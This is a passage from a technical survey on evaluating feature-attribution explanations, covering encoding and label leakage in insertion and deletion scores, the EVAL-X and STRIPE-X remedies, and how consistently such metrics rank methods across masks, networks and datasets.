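A high inclusion score is supposed to mean that the top-ranked features contain the evidence for a prediction. But an explanation can also score well through encoding, where the choice of features conveys the answer regardless of their values, or through label leakage, where the true label guides the choice of features and so looks more likely than it does given the full input. A surrogate model protects against much of the encoding problem but not against label leakage.

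### How a choice of features conveys the answer

Suppose a program has to explain the sentiment of each film review by showing one token. It shows a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. The punctuation has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film, but a second model trained on these explanations learns that a full stop goes with positive reviews and predicts the label as accurately as the program does. An evaluator who looked only at that accuracy would conclude that one punctuation mark was enough to explain a review's sentiment.

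Some methods learn such a code during training. L2X and INVASE jointly train a selector network, which chooses features from each input, and a predictor network, which predicts the label from those features. In 2021, Jethani and colleagues proved that when training also penalises each extra feature, the best solution selects at most one feature per input, provided that the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. The selector then classifies the input itself and encodes the label in the position of the feature it chooses. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with the predictor receiving only one pixel per image.

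ROAR has a similar weakness because it trains a new network on the masked images. Rong and colleagues give the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap covers the object, so masking always leaves a hole on the object's side, and the hole's position reveals the class to the retrained network. Here the leak lowers the heatmap's score, because a good heatmap is supposed to make accuracy fall.

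Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, and let $I$ be the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels, which the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, and the third is the part of the mask's information that the altered image doesn't reveal. If the removed pixels have a colour that occurs nowhere else, the network can reconstruct the mask exactly, so the third term is zero and all of the mask's information affects the result. ROAD fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, which makes the mask harder to reconstruct.

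### How EVAL-X exposes a code

EVAL-X is trained on random masks, so its training doesn't depend on the selector's choices. A random mask is as likely to leave only a full stop visible in a negative review as in a positive one with the same punctuation. Given only a full stop, EVAL-X should therefore return roughly the overall share of positive reviews, so the selector can no longer encode the label in its choice of what to leave visible.

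Jethani and colleagues tested this on four methods. Their method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks, while BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation but trains the selector and predictor together. The table gives the accuracy of predictions made from the selected pixels of MNIST digits.

| Method | The method's own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
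| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | **86.7%** |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, which about half of the patients had. The methods' own predictors were at least 73% accurate, but EVAL-X was only 52% to 54% accurate when given the regions that L2X, INVASE and BASE-X selected.

The exact figures call for some caution because EVAL-X's random training masks almost never leave just one pixel visible, so its output for L2X's selections is an extrapolation. The comparison also favours REAL-X, whose predictor has the same training objective as EVAL-X. Two radiologists provided a more independent check, though of plausibility rather than faithfulness. They ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed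 by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

### Encoding that EVAL-X misses

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. Let $v$ be the set of features that an explanation $e(x)$ selects, and $x_v$ their values. The explanation encodes if, for some of its selections,

$$P\bigl(y \mid x_v,\ e(x) = v\bigr) \neq P(y \mid x_v).$$

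Knowing that the method selected these features changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows their values. For example, a reader can't tell the sentiment of a review from a full stop in it, but can once they know that the program selected that full stop to show.

The definition also covers a less obvious case, in which one feature determines which of the others matter. In an example from Puli and colleagues, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fair coin flips. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$. An explanation limited to one feature shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. The feature shown is relevant, but the choice of feature also reveals the value of $c$, which the explanation leaves out.

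When the input contains only $a$, an ideal EVAL-X has no information about $c$, so it assigns the label that matches $a$ a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. But the label matches the shown feature 90% of the time, so the average log-likelihood is $0.9\log 0.7 + 0.1\log 0.3 = -0.44$. The other values in the table follow in the same way.

| Features shown | Encodes? | Model trained on the explanations | EVAL-X |
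|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ if $c=1$, $b$ if $c=0$ | Yes | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| $c$ and whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X lowers the score of the encoding explanation, but not below the scores of the two single-feature explanations that don't encode. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding. This guarantee is of limited use at the left end of an inclusion curve, where so few features are visible that the best possible score may be unattainable. ROAR has no such guarantee. Removing the feature that the encoding explanation shows leaves no information about the label, so ROAR gives that explanation its best score.

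Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score and call the result STRIPE-X. The penalty is an estimate of how much information the choice of features carries about the label beyond the values shown, multiplied by a weight of 20. They tested STRIPE-X on images with two animal pictures and a colour that determined which picture set the label. Under EVAL-X, showing only the picture that set the label scored −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always showing the same picture. Under STRIPE-X, the order reversed because the first method's score fell to −0.87 while the second's stayed at −0.61.

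The proof for STRIPE-X chooses a sufficiently large weight for each pair of explanations, so it doesn't guarantee that a fixed weight of 20 is enough to detect weak encoding. The standard is also strict, because it requires "always $c$", which by itself reveals nothing about the label, to score above an explanation that shows the relevant coin. This is reasonable if readers will assume unselected features don't matter, but less reasonable if they want the single most relevant feature.

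Puli and colleagues also tested REAL-X on the animal images, restricting it to one picture or colour patch. It selected the relevant picture and left out the colour on every image, so training on random masks didn't prevent encoding. REAL-X does better when it can choose how many features to show. In *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), it always selected the feature that determined which of two rules set the label, while INVASE selected it about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%.

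Ellinson and colleagues explain the figures near 50% with the example of a café whose profit depends on hot chocolate in cold weather and on iced drinks in warm weather. Temperature matters every day, but if the selector hides it only on warm days, the predictor can learn that a blank means "warm". Their method replaces hidden values with random draws from the data instead of a fixed blank, and it found the switch feature at a median rate of 100%.

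Language models can produce the same kind of explanation. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 reviews with one adjective for the day and one for the film, followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives as they were or swapped them. They told the model to select every word it had based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

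### When the true label guides the choice

Label leakage can occur without encoding. For example, an input might have two features that support different classes. Class A has a probability of 80% given feature 1 alone, class B has a probability of 80% given feature 2 alone, and each class has a probability of 50% given both. An attribution method that uses the true label can rank first whichever feature supports that label.

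| Features shown | Probability of the label if it is A | If it is B | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Always feature 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| The one that agrees with the true label | 0.8 | 0.8 | **−0.22** |

One feature now appears to predict the label far better than both together, because the label was used to choose which feature to show. A perfect surrogate doesn't prevent this, since 80% is the correct probability given either feature alone.

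Jethani and colleagues (2023) give the example of a discharge summary that contains the phrase "denies chest pain", for a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital. An explanation of the label "readmitted" that leaves out "denies" might make the chance look like 80%.

They proved three lemmas about when this can happen:

1. If a method uses the true label, part of the input can predict that label better on average than the whole input does.
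2. If a method uses only the input, this can't happen, whatever the data.
3. If a method explains the class that the model predicts, it can still make that class look more likely than it is for some inputs.

The second lemma holds because the expected log-likelihood for any input is highest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, which are the probabilities given the whole input. Showing less of the input lowers it by the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. In the example, always showing feature 1 lowers the expected log-likelihood by 0.22, from −0.69 to −0.92 (the figures are rounded).

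For the third lemma, suppose the predicted class has a probability of 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and 0.5 otherwise, and that $x_1$ equals 1 in 80% of cases, independently of $x_2$. When both features are 0, the class has a probability of 0.5 given the full input. Given only $x_2 = 0$, its probability is 0.9, because $x_1$ is usually 1. This overstatement raises the insertion score.

The same reasoning identifies the ranking with the highest iAUC. If the surrogate is perfect and the method can't use the true label, the best ranking minimises

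$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(F(y \mid x)\,\|\,F(y \mid x_{\text{top}_n})\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $F$ gives the true probabilities and $x_{\text{top}_n}$ contains the top $n$% of the features. It keeps the probabilities of all the classes close to their values for the whole input, instead of raising one of them. Jethani and colleagues call methods that compare these probabilities and prefer a small change "distribution-aware".

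Even this ranking doesn't necessarily put the most predictive $k$ features first for every $k$. If $x_3$ predicts the label almost perfectly alone, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ predict it poorly separately but perfectly together, then the best single feature is $x_3$ and the best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$. No ranking can put the best features first for both $k=1$ and $k=2$, because the best pair doesn't include $x_3$.

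### Ten methods on clinical data

Jethani and colleagues tested seven methods that explain a chosen class and three distribution-aware ones on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. The distribution-aware methods were REAL-X and two new ones, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL. The new methods compute Shapley values, but define the value of a set of features as the negative KL divergence between the surrogate's output for the whole input and its output for that set.

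When the seven class-based methods explained the true label, many of their curves rose above the performance with all features, on all three datasets. An imperfect surrogate could cause the same pattern by predicting better from partial inputs than from whole ones. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL can be used to estimate that error, because leakage can't affect them on average. Each rose slightly above all-feature performance on one dataset, by less than the class-based methods did, so Jethani and colleagues attribute most of the class-based methods' excess to leakage.

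The retinal photographs are the least reliable case. In the full collection, 73.5% were normal, but the evaluation used equal numbers of all five grades of disease. If the surrogate had learned the original proportions, its probabilities would be wrong for this test set, and the second lemma would not apply. Puli and colleagues also cite this experiment as one where surrogate error lets partial inputs outperform the full input.

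For the main comparison, the class-based methods explained the predicted class. The table gives the iAUC, where values closer to zero are better. A dash means Jethani and colleagues couldn't run the method on the summaries.

| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL (distribution-aware) | −0.075 | **−1.400** | −0.634 |
| REAL-X (distribution-aware) | **−0.068** | −1.879 | – |
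| SHAP-KL (distribution-aware) | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | **−0.614** |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | **−0.614** |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

Distribution-aware methods score best on two datasets, though REAL-X's lead over Grad-CAM on the heart recordings is well within the confidence intervals. REAL-X ranks second to last on the retinal photographs. That low rank is consistent with the theory, because none of the three methods maximises iAUC directly.

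Comparing methods that differ mainly in how they value a set of features tests the idea more fairly. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL do better than their class-based counterparts, SHAP-S and FastSHAP, on the heart recordings and the retinal photographs, although the intervals for SHAP-KL and SHAP-S overlap on the photographs. Both do slightly worse than their counterparts on the discharge summaries, where every method is only slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S scored −1.461. Considering all the classes therefore seems to help in most cases.

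### A preference for blurred heatmaps

The shape of a mask can affect a score even when it carries no information about the class. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Blurring a heatmap without using the model or the image therefore can't add information about the model. A test that usually gives blurred heatmaps better scores may be measuring something other than that information.

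They first prove that ROAR can reward a loss of information. In their example, two features are fair coin flips and the label equals the first. An attribution ranks the first feature on top half of the time and the second the other half, depending only on information about the model. After the top feature is removed, a retrained classifier can still reach 75% accuracy. If the attribution is then processed so that the first feature is always on top, the ranking no longer carries any information about the model, but accuracy falls to 50%, which ROAR counts as an improvement. The processing improves the score only because it happens to favour the feature that determines the label, so the proof shows that the problem can occur, but not that it is common.

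On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed either randomly scattered pixels or one random rectangle, without using the model to choose either. With half of the image missing, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2% when they formed a rectangle. A network can largely infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large block.

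Song and colleagues then applied two simple filters to nine kinds of heatmap, on three image collections and at three levels of removal. The table shows how often each filter improved the average score, out of 81 comparisons.

| Test | Maximum filter | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 | 76 |
| ROAD | 76 | 78 |

ROAD therefore has the same preference. Its filling hides the mask's outline but still restores scattered pixels more easily than solid blocks. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse. Among the unfiltered heatmaps, smoothness was also closely related to the ROAR result. A linear fit on total variation, which measures how much neighbouring values differ, accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

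Blurring could legitimately improve some rankings, because gradient heatmaps are noisy and averaging neighbouring scores may bring the important region to the top, even though the map as a whole contains less information. The comparison between random pixels and random rectangles doesn't have this ambiguity, and its effect is very large. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores. An evaluator could also compare each heatmap with random masks of similar smoothness, since a smooth heatmap can easily beat scattered random pixels.

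### Checks for leakage and encoding

The simplest protection against label leakage is to compute the attributions without the true labels and use the labels only for scoring. The evaluator can explain the predicted class or use a distribution-aware method.

For attributions whose origin is less clear, the evaluator can check whether any partial input has a higher average log-likelihood than the full input. A higher value points to leakage or surrogate error, and running SHAP-KL through the same surrogate gives a rough idea of the surrogate error. This check requires the true labels, because a partial input can't agree with the model's full-input prediction more than the full input itself does.

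A curve that stays below the full-input value may still contain leakage. In the two-feature example, suppose the method uses the true label to choose which feature to show for one input in ten and shows feature 1 for the rest. The average is then −0.85, which is better than the −0.92 without leakage but still below the full-input value of −0.69.

The check also can't detect encoding by a method that uses only the input, because such a method can't convey more about the label than the input contains. To detect this encoding, an evaluator can train one model on the explanations and another on random masks, then compare their predictions from the same selected features. A large gap, such as L2X's fall from 96.0% to 11.4%, indicates encoding. The gap can be much smaller when the method shows a relevant feature but hides the one that made it relevant, as with the three coins, where the scores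 are −0.33 and −0.44.

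## Whether the areas rank attribution methods consistently

Suppose an evaluator finds that integrated gradients has a better deletion area than LRP. Other people can use that finding only if it holds with other photographs, a new random seed, the opposite removal order, a different mask, or another network or dataset. If the ranking changes with the sample of photographs or the seed, the difference was noise. If it changes with the removal order or the mask, the two evaluations may be measuring different things. A change with the network doesn't necessarily count against the test, because a method can suit one network better than another, so both results may be right.

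Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used an approach from psychological testing to measure how consistently the areas rank attribution methods. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the methods, and measured how well the raters agreed. Agreement is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient, since a test that always ranked methods alphabetically would be perfectly consistent. The study did not compare repeat runs because its attribution methods and network were deterministic. KernelSHAP, LIME, RISE and masks made of noise all depend on random samples, so rankings that involve them should be repeated with several seeds.

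### Measuring agreement

To compare two rankings of the same $m$ methods, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two positions. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. A high value can hide a change at the top. If the best of eight methods drops to fourth place and the three below it each move up one, the correlation is still 0.86.

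For many rankings at once, Tomsett and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image ranks the methods identically and 0 if the rankings are random. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) gives the practical reason to want a high value: a ranking that holds for nearly all test images will probably hold for new ones too.

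Alpha is a strict standard, since it can be low even when two methods really differ on average. Suppose there are many images and the first method wins on a share $p$ of them. Two images chosen at random then give opposite rankings with probability $2p(1-p)$, compared with one half by chance, so $\alpha = (2p-1)^2$. Alpha is only 0.04 if the first method wins on 60% of the images, and 0.64 if it wins on 90%.

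A confidence interval for the average difference between two methods can be narrow even when the better method varies a lot from input to input. In the house-price experiment of Hama and colleagues, KernelSHAP's average lead over integrated gradients on insertion was 0.057, eight times its standard error. With 391 houses, that standard error implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 in the difference from house to house. If the differences are roughly normal, integrated gradients does better on about one house in three. Someone choosing a method for thousands of houses can rely on the average, but it doesn't show which method better explains the price of a particular house.

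Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, measured both kinds of stability for 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Alpha was low for most measures, and insertion had some of the lowest values. Alpha was generally highest on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the two simplest datasets. Their insertion test restores at most 15% of the pixels, so it covers only the start of the curve, where most of the image is still missing.

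The share of images on which one method beats another is easier to interpret than a difference in area. One study reported this share for DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT and takes much more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images by most measures. On MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every measure, so an evaluator who tested only on MNIST would have concluded that the extra computation brought no benefit.

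For each attribution method, Gevaert and colleagues computed the rank correlation across images between the scores from two masks, and then averaged over methods. On ImageNet, deletion scores with a constant colour had a correlation of 0.87 with those from a blur and 0.85 with those from random noise. For insertion, the correlation between constant colour and noise was lower, at 0.54. A high correlation means that the same images score high with both masks, perhaps because the network is especially confident about them. The two masks can still rank the methods differently.

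### Four rankings of three methods

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) show how the rankings of attribution methods change. They ranked LRP, gradient saliency and integrated gradients using two ways of filling the removed regions and both removal orders. One fill copies pixels from a random training image, and the other uses a diffusion model to generate plausible content.

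| Fill | Removed first | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | Most relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient saliency |
| Training image | Least relevant | LRP | Gradient saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most relevant | LRP | Gradient saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient saliency |

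LRP beats gradient saliency in all four rows. The rankings differ only in the position of integrated gradients, which is either first or last. Changing the fill switches it between the two, and so does changing the removal order.

To explain the pattern, Blücher and colleagues measure how the network responds to a mask without using any attribution. They remove superpixels in random order and take the area under the curve for the original class, averaged over orders. This average, which they call the reference-out-of-model-scope (R-OMS) score, is the area that a random ordering gets in the test itself. If the network still recognises the original class with many random superpixels removed, the score is high, and they regard the masked images as reliable inputs.

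The score varied most with the fill. Blücher and colleagues found that the choice of fill caused a typical interquartile range of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the superpixels' shape. Even two ResNet-50s responded differently to the same mask. One, trained on images altered in more elaborate ways, confidently predicted the correct class for heavily masked photographs, while the standard version didn't.

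A high R-OMS score doesn't prove that a mask is good, because the score can be high either when the network handles missing evidence well or when the mask fails to remove that evidence. A mask that changed nothing would get the highest score, and a diffusion model that replaces snow with more snow also keeps the score high.

The area for a random ordering limits how far a test can separate the methods. If the class probability starts near 1 and a random ordering has an area of 0.2, the best ranking can lower the most-relevant-first area by at most 0.2, but it can raise the least-relevant-first area by up to 0.8. Consistent with this, the gaps between the methods' curves across masks grew with the R-OMS score when the most relevant features went first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with it when the least relevant went first (−0.92). Where the gaps are small, small changes in the curves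 can change the ranking.

### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two orders. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) adds up the improvement over a random ordering on both tests, which means a lower area when the most relevant features go first and a higher one when the least relevant do. (One equation in their paper labels these directions the other way round, but their diagram of the curves and their later formulas use them as given here.) In symbols,

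$$\text{SRG} = (\text{R-OMS} - A_{\text{most}}) + (A_{\text{least}} - \text{R-OMS}) = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}},$$

where $A_{\text{most}}$ and $A_{\text{least}}$ are the two areas. The random ordering's area cancels out, which leaves the gap between the two removal curves that ABPC also measures.

The test of SRG used 100 ImageNet photographs and 40 masking strategies, which combined five fills, four numbers of superpixels and two ResNet-50s. It compared LRP, integrated gradients, gradient saliency, versions of the last two averaged over noisy inputs, input × gradient and a random ordering. Across the 40 strategies, removing the most relevant features first gave 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least relevant first gave 23. SRG gave seven, which differed only in swaps between adjacent methods low in the ranking. Scores also varied less with SRG. The variance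 of LRP's score across the strategies was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two separate gains.

The highest-scoring method, Shapley values, also outscored LRP when the attribution and the test filled gaps differently. When the test used simple inpainting, Shapley values computed with the same fill scored 0.47. Those computed with the worst-performing fill scored 0.40, and LRP scored 0.35.

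Picard and colleagues, by contrast, found SRG as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference to the earlier test's lack of baselines that remove a lot of information. This is only partly convincing, because that test included a baseline of pixels from random training images, which made the network's confidence fall quickly. The number of methods may matter more. Picard and colleagues ranked twelve methods, which are likely to include more near-ties than the seven that Blücher and colleagues ranked, and almost any change to the test can reverse a near-tie. Neither study reports how many of its reversals are larger than sampling error would produce, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

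Like ABPC, SRG can't show which of the two tests a ranking did well on. The cancellation removes the random ordering's area from the score, but the model still limits the score a ranking can reach in other ways. Blücher and colleagues give the best possible SRG as one, but the correct ranking for the four-feature linear model scores only 0.25.

### Different networks and datasets

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) varies the network and the dataset as well as the removal order. Its benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight attribution methods, six convolutional networks and four image datasets (satellite images, food, ImageNet and scenes). It tests 13 combinations of network and dataset with both removal orders, for a total of 26 cases.

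They computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings for nine of the combinations and called it strong if it exceeded 0.8. The correlation was strong in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the network changed, in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed, and in none between the two removal orders. As an example of how rankings shifted when the dataset changed, guided backpropagation did very well with a VGG-19 on ImageNet but came third from last with one on food.

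ROAD's method of filling in removed pixels had brought rankings with and without retraining close together on CIFAR-10. But when Duan and colleagues applied it to four cases, made from two combinations of network and dataset, they found no strong correlation between the rankings from any two. The rankings stayed almost the same across checkpoints from one network's training, but those checkpoints share a random start, so they don't show whether a second training run would give the same ranking.

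To produce an overall ranking, Duan and colleagues count how often each method beats each other method across the 26 cases. They convert each share of wins $P$ into log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, and give each method a score so that the differences between scores match these log-odds. Input × gradient comes first with 2.32 and integrated gradients second with 2.07. The gap of 0.25 corresponds to input × gradient beating integrated gradients in about 56% of the cases, little more than half.

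Four methods appear in both their leaderboard and the SRG scores that Blücher and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 with 25 superpixels, but in exactly the opposite order.

| Method | SRG, Blücher and colleagues | Meta-Rank score, Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | **0.35** | −0.22 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 2.07 |
| Input × gradient | 0.05 | **2.32** |

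Both groups designed their measure to overcome inconsistent rankings, yet their own rankings conflict. This may be partly because they remove different units. Duan and colleagues remove individual pixels, which favours methods that pick out scattered points. Blücher and colleagues remove superpixels and average the pixel scores within each one, so positive and negative scores can cancel. But when they used absolute values instead, input × gradient rose only to 0.19 and stayed last of the four. LRP also has several versions, so the two studies may not have tested the same one.

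Averaging over many cases makes a leaderboard harder to distort, but the result still depends on which cases are included, and ten of the 26 use satellite images. Gevaert and colleagues recommend testing on the developer's own network. For a developer with one network and one kind of data, that test is more useful than an average over 26 cases with conflicting results.

### Comparing an explanation with its inverse

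An area is also hard to interpret for a single input without knowing what other rankings would have scored. At the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, proposed to score each explanation against its opposite. They reverse the ranking, so that the top feature becomes the last, and subtract:

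$$\text{QGE} = q(e) - q(e_{\text{inv}}),$$

where $q$ is any quality measure, $e$ the explanation and $e_{\text{inv}}$ its inverse. A quality gap estimate (QGE) near zero means that the order is about as good as its reverse. A large positive value suggests that most other orders would do worse.

For the curves, this is the same calculation as SRG, because with the same baseline throughout, the insertion area of the reversed ranking equals the deletion area of the original ranking. Blücher and colleagues wanted rankings that don't depend on the mask, while Eiras-Franco and colleagues wanted to place one explanation among all possible explanations of the same prediction.

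A test of how well QGE preserves the order of the original scores used two tabular datasets small enough to score every possible feature ranking. On the first, which has ten features and so 3,628,800 rankings, QGE put 85% of the pairs of explanations in the same order as the original measure, a Kendall correlation of 0.70. On the second, which has nine features, the correlation was 0.74. Subtracting the average score of random explanations needed more than six random samples to match QGE, which needs only one extra evaluation.

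This advantage depends on drawing new random explanations for every explanation tested. If the evaluator draws them once per input and reuses them for every method, as Gevaert and colleagues do, it subtracts the same number from every score and the order doesn't change. QGE then does worse, because it reverses 15% of the pairs. Some of those reversals may be improvements, because QGE includes the deletion test, but we can't tell by checking whether the original order is preserved.

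The evidence on stability is more favourable. Eiras-Franco and colleagues used a consistency score from 0 to 1. It is high if scores and rankings stay stable under minor changes to the input or the network but change under disruptive ones. For pixel flipping, comparing each attribution with its inverse instead of a single random attribution raised the consistency score from 0.58 to 0.80 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.63 to 0.85 on ImageNet. They compared only three attribution methods, all based on gradients.

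### Choosing the settings to suit a method

If the best-scoring method changes between reasonable settings, an evaluator can choose settings that favor a particular method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this deliberately in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. On MNIST, with uniform noise as the mask, gradient saliency had the best deletion area (20.23, where lower is better) and LRP the worst (25.19). With a blur as the mask, LRP had the best (19.31), ahead of gradient saliency (22.96) and KernelSHAP (24.87).

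They then systematically searched 18 combinations of settings that are common in the literature, varying the number of pixels per step (three values), the mask (two kinds of noise and a blur), and whether the attributions were normalised. For each method, they looked for the combination that most improved its score relative to the other two. The table gives the results on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays.

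| Settings | LRP | Gradient saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen for LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen for gradient saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen for KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

The search found combinations that ranked gradient saliency first on all four image collections, LRP first on two and KernelSHAP first on one. On ImageNet, gradient saliency stayed first under all three combinations the search picked, though one of them brought the three methods within 1% of each other.

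Wickstrøm and colleagues also searched for the settings that gave each method its lowest score, which cut LRP's area on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86. This drop does not necessarily mean that the ranking is unstable. The areas appear to be sums over the steps rather than averages, so removing twice as many pixels per step would roughly halve the score without changing the ranking. The drop does show how misleading it is to copy a competitor's score from another paper.

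The proposed remedy, the Mean Resilience Rank, ranks the methods under every allowed combination of settings and averages the ranks. With three methods, the best possible value is 0 and the worst is 0.67. Over all four collections, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and gradient saliency 0.41. Gradient saliency came last, although it had ranked first on three of the four collections under the standard settings. Its average rank was the worst of the three even on ImageNet, so it must have ranked below another method under some of the allowed settings there too. The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is much smaller than their standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31.

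Averaging makes it harder to benefit from one lucky setting, but it requires 18 evaluations instead of one. Someone also still has to choose which settings to include, and adding several kinds of blur would give more weight to whichever method does well with blurs. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier, and that the ranks depend on which methods are compared.

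### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attributions, based on the choices that define them, such as the value function, the baseline and the path between baseline and input. A comparison by areas adds further choices. For readers to be able to check it, a paper should state:

- the unit of removal, how pixel scores were combined into larger units, and how ties and signs were handled;
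- the exact mask, including the width of a blur or the range of the noise, and whether any method shares it;
- the order of removal, the percentages tested, where removal stopped, and whether the area is a sum or an average;
- the class explained, the quantity measured, and the model that made the predictions;
- the areas for a random ordering and for an intact and a fully masked input;
- the number of inputs and seeds, with confidence intervals for the paired differences and the share of inputs on which each method won;
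- every setting tried, including those left out of the main table, and which ones the researchers fixed before seeing any scores.

Reporting results for both removal orders and at least two quite different masks would let readers see whether the ranking depends on either. Researchers can also publish the model's output for every method, input and removal percentage. For eight methods, 1,000 inputs and 13 percentages, that is 104,000 numbers per mask and removal order, which fit in a small file. Without running the model again, anyone can then recompute the areas, test the differences and count how often the top-ranked method changes.

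## What a high area shows about faithfulness

Sarpong and Commey state that a faithful attribution gives steep insertion and deletion curves. Evaluators usually reason in the other direction, from a good area to a faithful attribution. That inference needs three further premises:

- only the order of the scores matters, not their sizes;
- one order can serve for every number of features shown;
- an attribution can't get a high area without being faithful.

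### The sizes of the scores

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* calls a metric value-agnostic if any two attributions with the same feature ranking get the same score. Insertion and deletion areas have this property, so an input with $d$ features can produce at most $d!$ different areas.

In the linear model with coefficients 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the coefficients are the correct attribution. The vector (0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.94) ranks the features in the same order, so it also gets the best possible insertion area, 0.625. But it assigns 94% of the output to a feature that contributes 40%. Explanation infidelity detects this error. It is 0 for the correct attribution and 0.10 for the other if each perturbation sets one feature to zero.

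Martino and Tschiatschek also evaluate attributions with Magnitude Aligned Scoring, a variant of the two curves that accounts for the sizes of the attributions. A method scores higher when the share of the total attribution restored so far matches the confidence the classifier has recovered. After one step in the linear example, 94% of the wrong vector's total has been restored, but only 40% of the output.

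Kwon and Zou argue that scores needn't add up to the prediction, because multiplying them all by a constant leaves the order unchanged. This is a good reason to ignore the overall scale, but the vector above also gets the proportions between features wrong. Wrong proportions matter if a doctor uses the scores to tell a patient that blood pressure accounts for most of the risk, though not if someone only wants to see the five most important words.

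### One order for every number of features

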